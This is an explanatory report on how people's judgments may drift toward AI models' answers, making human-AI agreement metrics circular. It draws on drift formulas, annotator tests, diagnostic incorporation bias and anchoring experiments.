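# Human drift toward AI judgments and the circularity of agreement metrics

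## Human judgments as the standard for AI systems

Developers and researchers often judge an AI system by comparing its answers with people's labels, ratings or opinions on the same questions. These are the reference judgments, also called the human baseline, and any score of how closely a model matches them is an agreement metric. The comparison works as a test only if the reference judgments are independent of the model. That assumption is less safe than it was when almost nobody had used a language model, because people now read model output at work, in search results and in conversation. Their own judgments may move toward the model's over time, which this report calls drift toward the model. Circular agreement is agreement that exists partly because the model influenced the people it is compared with. It can raise a score even though the system has not improved.

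### Where people supply the answer key

Some tasks have an outside criterion, a standard of correctness that depends on neither the model nor people who have seen its answers. A chess program wins or loses, and a computer can check a formal proof. No such standard settles whether a comment is insulting or a summary reads well, so evaluators ask people to judge. They use these judgments for at least three purposes.

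Human judgments serve as the standard when models label text. A researcher who wants to know how many of a million comments are toxic cannot read them all, so they pay people to label a few hundred and have a model label the same ones. If the two sets of labels match well enough, the model labels the rest. Some researchers already prefer the model to the people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) quotes an early paper by Gilardi and colleagues suggesting that ChatGPT may do better than crowd workers.

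People also check the models that grade other models. Rating outputs by hand is slow, so developers use a judge model instead, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM means large language model). *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual check. Evaluators have several people rate each output in a set, reduce those ratings to a single "gold label" per output, and count how often the judge model gives the same label. A judge model that passes then replaces the human raters. Its ratings determine which outputs a filter blocks, what share of a system's outputs count as toxic, or which of two systems wins more head-to-head comparisons. A fault in the human labels can affect all of these results.

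The remaining use concerns opinions. A researcher asks a model the same survey question many times and compares the distribution of its answers with that of a national sample. The question has no correct answer. Human judgment is itself the target, because the researcher wants the model to match the spread of views in the population.

### How agreement becomes a number

Suppose that people and a model each label the same 100 comments as toxic or not toxic, with these results:

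| | Model: toxic | Model: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: toxic | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| People: not toxic | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Percent agreement, which Guerdan and colleagues call the hit rate, is the share of items with matching labels:

percent agreement = matching items / all items = (15 + 70) / 100 = 85%

The agreement figure makes any model look better than it is when one label is common. A model that called every comment "not toxic" would still agree with people 75% of the time.

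Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. Let A be the observed agreement and C the agreement to expect if people and model each kept their own overall rates but handed out labels at random. People call 25% of the comments toxic and the model calls 20% toxic, so C = (0.25 × 0.20) + (0.75 × 0.80) = 0.65. Then:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

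A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The model that always answers "not toxic" scores exactly 0.

F1 looks at one category, usually the rare one that matters:

F1 = 2 × both toxic / (2 × both toxic + only model toxic + only people toxic) = 30 / (30 + 5 + 10) ≈ 0.67

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (15 of the 20 comments that the model flagged, or 75%) and recall (15 of the 25 that people flagged, or 60%). The 70 comments that both the model and people judged harmless do not affect the score.

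For opinions, researchers compare whole distributions of answers, using measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure sums p × log(p / q) over all answer options, where p is the share of people and q the share of model answers choosing an option. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If 60% of people and 90% of the model's answers favour a policy, and the rest oppose it, the divergence is about 0.31 with natural logarithms.

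### Consistency and correctness

High agreement shows that raters apply some common standard, but not that the standard is right. Two clerks who learned the same wrong rule will agree on every form they process. Chehbouni and colleagues make this point using measurement theory, the social-science study of how scores relate to the concepts behind them. Random error makes a measurement unreliable, so that repeated attempts give different results, while systematic error makes it invalid even if repeated attempts agree. Drift toward the model would be a systematic error, and raters who had all shifted the same way would look as consistent as before, perhaps more so.

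Researchers have mostly defended judge models by showing that their scores correlate with human scores. Chehbouni and colleagues note that this argument assumes the human scores are valid. There are reasons to doubt this that have nothing to do with AI influence. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found vague instructions and criteria that were undefined or changed from study to study. They also describe how researchers reused SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings of news summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5. Later researchers gave judge models other definitions of fluency and other scales, and had them rate summaries singly or in pairs, but still treated the original ratings as the target.

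The format of the question can change which judge model looks best. Guerdan and colleagues studied forced-choice ratings, where a rater must pick one option even if more than one seems reasonable. The alternative is to let raters mark every option they find reasonable, their "response set". Suppose 100 people must say whether a comment is toxic, and 30 answer yes and 70 answer no. If the 70 would accept only "no", then 30% of the group find "toxic" a reasonable label. If 21 of the 70 would also have accepted "yes", the figure is 51%. A platform that removes whatever at least half of people could reasonably call toxic would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, although the forced-choice tally is the same in both. A judge model can match that tally perfectly and still differ from the raters in how it picks an answer when both seem reasonable.

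*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models in its final version. The judge models ranked highest by forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In the preprint's SummEval example, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first for fluency on one forced-choice metric, a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the share of summaries that were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo for its agreement score increased the error in that estimate by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. After choosing "not fluent", some models would also have accepted "fluent" about 10% of the time and others 53%.

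An important limit of this evidence is that Guerdan and colleagues had only forced-choice ratings from people. They therefore modelled the human response sets, trying the range of habits they had measured in the judge models, so the 31% depends on people falling somewhere in that range. A weaker assumption is enough for the more basic result that agreement scores and rankings can change with how people answer, even when their views of the items stay the same. Reference judgments are also measurements, and factors other than the model's quality can affect them.

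### The argument in steps

Exposure to a model's judgments, whether during a rating task or earlier in ordinary life, may be one such influence.

1. People regularly encounter model judgments.
2. This exposure moves their own judgments toward the model's.
3. Reference judgments come from people with such exposure.
4. Agreement metrics do not record who moved.
5. Rising agreement can therefore overstate alignment, that is, how far a model has come to act on what people value and want.

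The formulas show that these metrics do not record whether the people or the model changed. If the people and the model swap places in the table above, percent agreement, kappa and F1 keep their values (for F1, precision and recall trade places). The Kullback–Leibler divergence does change, but it still compares only two sets of answers, with no information about what either looked like a year earlier. Simple arithmetic shows that a score can rise even when the model's answers stay the same.

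Whether exposure to AI changes people's judgments, and in which direction, is an empirical question and probably the most contestable part of the argument. Someone who finds a chatbot's opinions irritating might move away from them, in which case agreement would understate progress. The effect also depends on which model people use. A person who talks only to ChatGPT may drift toward ChatGPT's answers, but this inflates another model's score only to the extent that the two models give similar answers.

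The premise about where reference judgments come from holds for only some datasets. SummEval dates from 2021 and Civil Comments, a standard collection of toxicity ratings, from 2019. ChatGPT became public in 2022, so its use cannot have influenced those ratings. The worry applies to judgments that evaluators collect now, especially for comparisons over time in which they test each new model against newly collected human ratings.

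### How many people have contact with model judgments

Contact with AI models is now common. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than 1 billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In November, its head of consumer products, Adam Fry, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, according to the Chinese technology news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026).

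In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that 51% do not use chatbots, 25% use them several times a week or less, and 24% use them every day, including 4% who use them almost constantly.

Other pollsters asked about AI or language models in general and got higher totals. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that half of adults had used AI in the past week, based on a March survey of 2,021 people. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% had used a language model in the past week in May, up from 52% in early 2025. The gap between those two surveys is probably due more to differences in wording and sampling than to two months of growth.

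The share of US adults using AI at least six days a week also rose quickly, from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. These levels don't match Pew's 24% for daily use because the questions differ, so the trend within Edelman's series is safer to rely on than the levels.

People who don't use chatbots can still be exposed to AI output. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another tenth were unsure whether they had. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), so a pool of raters that skews young would have more exposure than the general public. Among all adults, 44% use ChatGPT, while about one in ten or fewer use each of Claude and Grok. If drift happens, it seems most likely to favour ChatGPT and models that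 answer like it.

These figures measure chatbot use, which only loosely indicates how often people encounter the relevant kind of judgment. Asking a chatbot for a recipe need not change anyone's idea of what counts as a toxic comment. The difference can be large for politics. Only 13% of adults in the February survey got news from chatbots, and *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found 8% using them for information about that year's elections. The premise that people encounter model judgments therefore holds in general, but applying it to a particular set of reference judgments requires knowing what those raters used the models for.

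### Three routes of influence

A model's answers can get into reference judgments in three ways, and an evaluator has a different degree of control over each.

AI influences human judgments most directly when a model's answer is on the screen during the task. To save time, a labelling tool may fill in the model's suggestion and ask the person to confirm or correct it. The suggestion can then pull the person's decision toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Because the evaluator designed the screen, they know about this influence and can remove it.

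Carry-over is influence that remains when a person later judges new items without seeing the model's answer. It may start within a single job, when a rater works through a hundred suggestions and then continues alone, or it may come from months of ordinary chatbot use. Hiding the model's answer does not remove this influence, and the evaluator usually has no record of what the rater read beforehand. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39% of language-model users said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. This self-reported reliance makes carry-over plausible, but it is not a measurement of changes in judgment.

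An AI-written response is an answer that a person submits as their own although a model produced all or part of it. A crowd worker who pastes the question into a chatbot and submits the reply has not drifted toward the model's judgment, and may disagree with the reply or never have read it. AI-written responses therefore produce circular agreement even if exposure to AI never changes anyone's mind. If the model under test also wrote the answer, the evaluator is comparing the model with itself, and the score for that item provides no information about people.

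## How agreement can rise while the model stays the same

Evaluators want people and models to agree, so a definition of circular agreement has to separate the agreement that exposure caused from the agreement that would have existed anyway. Imagine the same people judging the same items in two situations, once after contact with the model's judgments and once without it. Then:

circular agreement = agreement with exposed judgments − agreement with unexposed judgments

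If a model matches 76% of people's judgments, and would have matched 70% if they had not been exposed to it, six percentage points of the agreement are circular. An evaluator can measure the 76% but has to estimate the 70%, for example from people who have had little contact with the model. The difference is negative if exposure pushed people away from the model's answers.

### The drift formula

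Suppose the developer keeps one version of the model frozen, and at the start it agrees with people on a share A0 of judgments. In each round of exposure, such as a labelling job or a year of chatbot use, each of people's judgments that differs from the model's answer switches to that answer with probability p, and no judgment switches away.

Disagreement starts at 1 − A0 and shrinks by the same proportion each time. After one round it is (1 − A0)(1 − p), after two rounds (1 − A0)(1 − p)², and so on. Agreement after n rounds is therefore:

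A(n) = 1 − (1 − A0)(1 − p)^n

If A0 = 70% and p = 0.2, the first round removes a fifth of the 30 points of disagreement, raising agreement to 76%. Each later round removes a fifth of the remaining disagreement. If people and the model both answer "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and Cohen's kappa is 2A − 1.

| Rounds of exposure | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 0.40 |
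| 1 | 76.0% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 80.8% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 84.6% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 90.2% | 0.80 |

With balanced answers, F1 equals percent agreement, so it also rises from 0.70 to 0.90. A developer seeing these numbers in successive evaluations would probably conclude that the model had improved a lot. But a new version would need to change its answers on 20 of every 100 items to reach 90% against the original judgments, and the frozen model has changed none. The effect also occurs in practice. In the experiment behind *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), F1 rose when researchers scored a model against labels people had made after seeing its suggestions.

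The circular part of the score is (1 − A0)(1 − (1 − p)^n), so models that start with low agreement gain the most. Five rounds add about 34 points to a model that starts at 50% agreement but only 7 points to one that starts at 90%. Drift can therefore raise the score of a popular model substantially even when its answers are mediocre.

Drift toward a popular model also changes its rivals' scores, and can change which model ranks first. In the example, about 20 judgments in every 100 switch to the popular model's answer over five rounds. If the questions are yes/no, a rival that gives the popular model's answer on three quarters of those items gains 15 points and loses 5, for a net rise of 10. A rival that gives the popular model's answer on only a quarter of them drops by 10 points, even though it had matched people's original views on most of those items.

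### Changing the assumptions

The least realistic assumption is that no judgment switches away from the model. People change their minds for unrelated reasons, and someone who labels the same comment twice sometimes gives different answers. Let q be the probability that a judgment matching the model switches away in a given round. Agreement then moves toward p / (p + q) instead of 100%. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the limit is 80%, and agreement reaches only about 78% after five rounds.

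A fairly low rate of switching away from the model cancels the rise, because at 70% agreement matching judgments outnumber differing ones. The two flows balance when 0.7 × q = 0.3 × 0.2, which gives a q of about 0.086. At that rate, a differing judgment is still more than twice as likely to move toward the model as a matching one is to move away. The model can therefore have a lot of influence while the agreement score stays flat.

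Exposure may also affect only some items. Few people will change their minds about whether an outright threat is toxic, but more might about a sarcastic joke. If only 10 of the 30 disputed judgments are open to influence, agreement can never pass 80%, and it reaches 76.7% after five rounds. The curve flattens early, so an evaluator who started measuring late could wrongly conclude that people had never drifted. A rise of a few points can still matter, because the items on which good models differ are often borderline.

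Retraining makes drift and improvement hard to separate. Suppose people and the model start out disagreeing on 30 of 100 items. In each round, people adopt the model's answer on 20% of the disputed items. The developer then trains the model on people's latest judgments, and the model adopts the human answer on half of the items still in dispute. Only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the disagreement survives each round, so agreement rises from 70% to 88% after one round and to 99.7% after five. But the final model would match people's original judgments on only about 90% of items, because the model changed its answer on about 20 of the disputed items and people changed theirs on about 10. By the standard of the original judgments, 20 points of the increase are real improvement and the other 10 are circular, but an evaluator couldn't work out this split from the final score alone. They would have to score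 old and new versions of the model against old and new human judgments. Models that adapt to their users during a conversation would complicate the comparison further.

### Why a stricter test does not escape

Percent agreement and kappa come with no natural cut-off for deciding that a model may replace human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that gives a yes or no answer:

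1. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each item, they count how many of the remaining people chose the model's label and how many chose the left-out person's label.
3. They work out how often the model did at least as well as the left-out person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The recommended margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, to allow for the lower cost of model labels.
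4. They repeat this for every person. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues examined, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompting method. Other researchers now use the test to justify automatic grading. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applies it to students' answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of 103 grading criteria, although only 42% of all combinations passed.

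The test is fairer than a raw agreement score because it compares the model with individual people, who often differ from the majority too. But it still uses the remaining annotators as the standard. Suppose three people all consider a comment harmless and the model calls it toxic. The model loses to each of them. If exposure to the model then moves two of them to "toxic", the model ties with those two and beats the third, who now looks like the worst annotator despite being the only one the model did not influence.

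The drift formula shows how fast this can happen. Suppose three people agree with one another on every item and with the model on 70% of items. The left-out person does better than the model on 30% of the items and never does worse, so the model fails at every recommended margin. Now suppose that in each round, each judgment that differs from the model's has an independent 0.2 probability of switching to match it. The person's lead falls from 30 points to 14 after one round, 5 after two and less than 1 after three. After the third round, the model would usually pass with 100 items, even at the strictest recommended margin, and from the fourth round it does better than the person.

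In the same paper, Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for labels from a fixed set of categories, a judge that always gives the majority label gets the highest possible score in their comparison. If the majority moves toward the model's labels, the model gets closer to this ideal without changing.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a successor for datasets in which different people label different items. It replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the group drops by more than a small margin. On a set of photographs with known correct labels, it passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. The human labels for those photographs date from 2019, however, so language models could not have influenced them.

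Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. They simulated such errors by giving each item one tempting wrong label, which both the people and the model chose in about half of their mistakes. The test still accepted all the simulated models that were more accurate than the people, and only 2% of those that were less accurate. This result is reassuring about ordinary shared misconceptions, but it is weaker evidence about drift, because the simulated people were no more likely to make a mistake on an item when the model had made one. With drift, people pick up the model's particular mistakes, and the overlap grows with exposure.

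More elaborate statistics on the same labels cannot solve this problem. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) list "circular validation" among the risks of using language models as annotators in education research. They recommend checking labels against evidence from outside the rating exercise, such as whether the labels predict the intended outcome and whether a tutoring system trained on them helps students learn. Such evidence would expose an error that raters and the model share, but it doesn't exist for many of the judgments that models now imitate.

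### Incorporation bias in medicine

Medical researchers call the same error incorporation bias. A study of diagnostic accuracy compares a test with a reference standard, which settles who has the disease. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) explains that incorporation bias occurs when patients are classified partly by the result of the test under study. It inflates both sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. One study measured how well a blood protein called troponin T predicts major cardiac events, but counted a raised troponin T level as proof of a heart attack, which was one of those events.

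The problem is harder to notice when experts supply the diagnosis. In a study of a blood test for heart failure, two cardiologists decided which patients had the condition after seeing their chest X-rays but not their blood test results. The researchers reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. According to Kohn and colleagues, this showed only that heart size had weighed heavily in the cardiologists' decisions. Someone evaluating an AI model can make the same mistake by hiding that model's answers from raters but letting them consult another model that gives similar answers.

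Medicine guards against this circularity in two main ways. If the reference standard combines several tests, researchers leave out the test under study. If experts make the diagnosis, researchers don't show them the test result. Ransohoff and Feinstein stated the general rule that interpreting the test and establishing the true diagnosis should be independent.

When a reference standard can't be independent of the test being judged, a study can still be useful if we know which way the bias probably runs. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss research on whether scans can detect a blocked shunt, a tube that drains fluid from a child's brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeon's decision to operate, and the surgeons had almost certainly looked at the scans. This would make the scans look more accurate than they are. The scans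 performed poorly anyway, so the bias did not undermine the conclusion that they were unreliable. Likewise, if a model agrees poorly with people who have used it for years, drift toward the model cannot explain the low score. High agreement from the same people is much harder to interpret, because drift could have contributed to it.

Kohn and colleagues also explain that errors in the reference standard, such as those in human labels, can distort a test's measured accuracy. The test looks worse than it is if its errors are independent of the standard's, and better if the errors coincide. In the running example, suppose that people and the model are each right on about 82% of yes/no questions and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 70% of the questions, which understates the model's accuracy by 12 points. After five rounds of drift they agree on 90%, which overstates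 it by 8 points. Both sides are still 82% accurate if the model was right in half of the original disputes, because people then gain as many correct answers as they lose by switching.

### Criterion contamination in personnel psychology

Psychologists who design hiring tests face a similar problem, which they call criterion contamination. They check a test by comparing applicants' scores with a criterion, often a supervisor's later rating of job performance. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a critical reasoning test and then rates that employee's decision-making. Knowing the score can affect the rating as much as the employee's ability does, or more. The test then appears to predict performance partly because its own result influenced the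 rating.

The term also covers other irrelevant influences on the criterion. Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, found that how much supervisors liked their subordinates was very strongly associated with the ratings, independently of the subordinates' ability. This bias makes a test look better only if the test also rewards whatever makes people likeable, as an interview might.

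The main safeguard is to withhold test scores from supervisors until they finish their ratings. Researchers can also look for other influences, as Lefkowitz and Battista did, and try to rule them out.

Researchers who evaluate AI already use blinding. For *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three of its authors labelled 299 model responses for inappropriate agreement with the user, without seeing the labels of the AI grader they were checking. The grader's kappa with the human majority was 0.84. Because of the blinding, anchoring on the grader's labels does not explain this result.

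Blinding gives less protection against carry-over. It can hide a particular result, such as an employee's test score from a supervisor or a patient's blood test from a cardiologist. But a rater who has spent two years reading a chatbot's explanations of what counts as rude or well written may apply the chatbot's standards even to comments that are new to both of them. The closest medical parallel is a doctor whose whole idea of a disease comes from the test under study, and the usual safeguards would not be enough there either.

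### Similar problems with different causes

Circular agreement is easy to confuse with test questions leaking into training data. A model that has seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training can score well by repeating them. Such a leak does not change the raters' judgments, and researchers can fix it by writing new questions and keeping them private. New questions do not fix circular agreement, because raters apply their changed standards to every item.

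The remedies for drift and leakage can conflict. Labels that people made before they had used chatbots are safe from drift, but the longer a dataset has been public, the more likely models have trained on it. Calderon and colleagues say SummEval may have been in the training data of the models they tested, so an evaluator who goes back to it to avoid drift may get a score inflated by leakage. Old labels that have stayed private would avoid both problems.

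Model collapse is the deterioration of models that learn from the output of earlier models. Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose, for example, that 1% of an earlier model's sentences use some unusual phrase, and that a developer trains the next model on 100 of its sentences. The phrase has a 37% chance of being absent from those 100 sentences, in which case the new model may never produce it. The same risk recurs with each generation. Collapse changes the model, usually for the worse, and can happen without anyone changing their mind, whereas circular agreement can raise the score of a model that nobody has retrained. The two problems combine when developers train new models on human judgments that have already drifted, since the training data then contains earlier models' answers repeated by people.

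AI graders create another kind of circularity. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, studies search systems that find documents and write answers from them. Developers increasingly build a judge model into such a system, for instance to choose documents, and evaluators then score the system with the same or a similar judge. The system is in effect already fitted to the grader's preferences. Dietz compares this to defining relevance as the top 20 results of BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method. BM25 would then get a perfect score even though it is not a perfect search method.

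Human assessors found that adding a judge model improved several entries in a 2024 search competition, and Dietz does not argue that developers should stop using judge models inside their systems. But researchers validated the judges on older systems that did not contain them, so the validation may not hold for newer systems that do. As more systems adopt the same judges, scores become a weaker measure of quality, and a worse system can look like an improvement. In this case, the systems have moved toward the judges, and people's opinions may not have changed at all.

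Dietz's main safeguard is to collect fresh human judgments in every evaluation cycle and to give graders human-written material that a language model could not have guessed, such as lists of facts a good answer should contain. The reasoning is that developers can build a judge model into a system as a reusable component but cannot do this with human judges. This is true, but the human judges may still have taken some of their standards from the same judge models. Fresh judgments protect against systems tuned to an AI grader only to the extent that the people giving them have not drifted toward it too.

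## What happens to people's judgments after they see a model's answers

The drift formula needs a value for p, the probability that a differing judgment switches to the model's answer after a round of exposure. The 0.2 used earlier was only an illustration. Several experiments have measured how far people's judgments move toward an AI's answer, some while the answer was visible and others after it was removed. The effects are often large, though most of the evidence comes from short sessions on simple tasks.

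### Anchoring on suggested labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured how much a model's suggestions changed people's labels and how much those changes raised the model's score. They hired 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from two datasets of recorded community conversations, with 200 excerpts in each. Residents talked about vaccines and about getting help during the COVID-19 pandemic in the New York dataset, and about local problems such as housing and street violence in the Boston one.

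Annotators of the New York excerpts chose from 20 labels that community workers had written. One label, for example, marked excerpts in which family or friends had influenced a health decision, and another marked mistrust of the vaccine. Annotators could apply several labels to an excerpt or none. Five people annotated each excerpt, and the researchers normally kept a label if at least three of them applied it.

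A control group labelled the New York excerpts without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels for the same excerpts. One group got them as a plain list of suggested tags, one got the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one saw them already highlighted on the form. Each person worked in only one condition. The researchers also repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and ran the control and plain GPT-4 list conditions on the Boston set.

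To measure the pull of the suggestions, they calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the human group had also applied:

overlap = labels given by both GPT-4 and the group / labels given by GPT-4

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | GPT-4 suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

At the usual threshold of three of five votes, majorities who had not seen GPT-4's suggestions left out 60% of its labels, while majorities who had seen them left out only 13% to 19%. If seeing a suggestion never made a majority drop a label it would otherwise have applied, the suggestions led majorities to accept roughly 70% to 80% of the labels they would otherwise have left out. That is far more than the 0.2 in the earlier example, although it describes the votes of five-person groups, not single judgments.

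Unanimity also rose, most of all when the labels were already highlighted. Researchers usually take annotators' agreement as a sign of reliable labels, but here five people agreed more often because they had all seen the same suggestion. The labels that GPT-4 had influenced would therefore have scored higher on the usual quality check.

The effect on the model's score was just as large. GPT-4's F1, averaged across the 20 labels, was 0.47 against the control group's annotations and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. GPT-4's answers were identical in both comparisons, so the model was effectively frozen. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers scored it against people who had seen Llama's suggestions. As the drift formula predicts, the gains tended to be largest where agreement had been lowest. GPT-4's F1 for the label on health education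 and support rose from 0.20 to 0.76, but for discussion of the post-pandemic future it was 0.81 both times.

Anchoring can also change the conclusions a researcher draws from the labels. The control group found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, which made this one of the rarest labels. The group that saw GPT-4's plain list found 19, enough to tie for the second most common personal motivation. A health department might plan quite different campaigns depending on which set of results it read.

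The annotators did not seem careless. They failed about 12% of simple comprehension questions, with no significant difference between conditions. Those who saw suggestions did not work faster, taking 66 to 91 seconds per New York excerpt compared with 54 in the control group, though some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also felt they understood the task better. An evaluator checking speed, attention or confidence for signs of anchoring would therefore have found none.

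### Correcting a mistake or replacing a reading

The increase in agreement does not show whether the suggestions made the labels worse. A person checking an excerpt against 20 labels can easily miss one that applies. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, found several such omissions. In one, the annotators overlooked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, but a language model caught it. Some of the 15 additional excerpts about data-based decisions could also be ones that people had missed.

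Schroeder and colleagues compared crowdworkers with other crowdworkers and had no outside criterion for judging the labels. Their design therefore shows that the suggestions changed the labels, but not which labels were better. The people who wrote the list of labels could reread the disputed excerpts and decide which labels fit their definitions, but this would settle only the cases that the definitions clearly cover.

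The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with people. With GPT-4's labels as the standard, Llama's average F1 was 0.62. Perhaps both models interpreted the labels in a way that people did not. Or they may have applied the definitions fairly well while the crowd's labels were noisy, since random mistakes by people lower everyone's agreement with them. Noise is probably part of the explanation, because agreement among annotators in a preliminary exercise was only low to moderate. Whatever the reason, the models were similar enough that suggestions from GPT-4 would probably have raised Llama's score too, even if no annotator had seen Llama's answers.

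*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some help in telling corrections from substitutions. The researchers sorted texts by whether several language models gave them the same label, then measured how often experts agreed with one another. Experts agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60% of the time where the models disagreed. On the texts where the models agreed, attentive non-expert coders did about as well as experts, but crowdworkers agreed much less often.

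Whether a model's suggestion improves a person's label probably depends on the text. When the models agree on a label and a crowdworker gives a different one, a suggestion will often correct a mistake. But experts are often divided on texts where the models disagree, and there a suggestion from one model may replace one defensible reading with another. The F1 between GPT-4 and Llama was only 0.62, which suggests that the New York labels included many such texts. Showing everyone the same suggestion for those texts hides real disagreement.

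When there is an answer key, researchers can see when people accept wrong suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions. Some participants only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct them. Those who also had to make corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonus payments for good performance had no consistent effect.

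Attitudes to AI predicted accuracy better than demographic factors did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation. Two labelling companies could therefore give the same model different scores because one recruits more AI enthusiasts or makes disagreeing take more effort. Beck and colleagues also note that studies of pre-filled labels often measure quality by how well annotators agree, which can overstate quality for the reason already seen in the New York data.

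### Whether experts resist

Schroeder and colleagues studied only crowdworkers and left the study of experts to later work. The closest evidence on experts comes from medicine, where researchers can compare diagnoses with a known answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

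Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports that a simulated AI that was right 86% of the time made physicians and medical students more accurate overall at diagnosing ear infections. The most experienced physicians benefited most. Students were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, and the least experienced physicians were the next most likely.

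These results are a reason to doubt that expert raters are immune to anchoring, but they don't show how large the effect would be on subjective labels. It may be larger, because someone deciding whether a joke is insulting has less evidence for rejecting a suggestion than a radiologist has in a scan. But people often have firmer views about insults than about an ambiguous shadow on a scan, which could make the effect smaller.

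Annotation teams now know about the problem but handle it differently. *ROBoto2* (2025) presents a tool that helps experts judge how far flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its results. The experts see all of the model's output and can change any part of it. The developers can count these changes but acknowledge that they have not measured how seeing the output affects the experts' answers. An expert who leaves an answer unchanged might have agreed with it independently, or might have answered differently without the model. The *WhoSaidIt* team instead showed model outputs only after annotators had made their first judgments. This prevents the model's answer for an item from anchoring the annotator's first judgment of it, but answers seen for earlier items can still influence that judgment.

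### Learning an AI's bias from earlier answers

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested for this kind of carry-over. Participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, so an unbiased person would answer "more sad" 50% of the time.

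The AI learned its bias from people. Fifty participants judged 100 sets each and answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad". Noise in the human answers explains most of this amplification. When training labels give a network little information about how to tell two kinds of image apart, always giving the slightly more common answer is a good way to match the labels. The researchers confirmed this by training the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", after which it gave that answer every time. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, the bias did not grow.

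A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased AI. They first judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials, each person gave an answer, saw the AI's answer to the same set, and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

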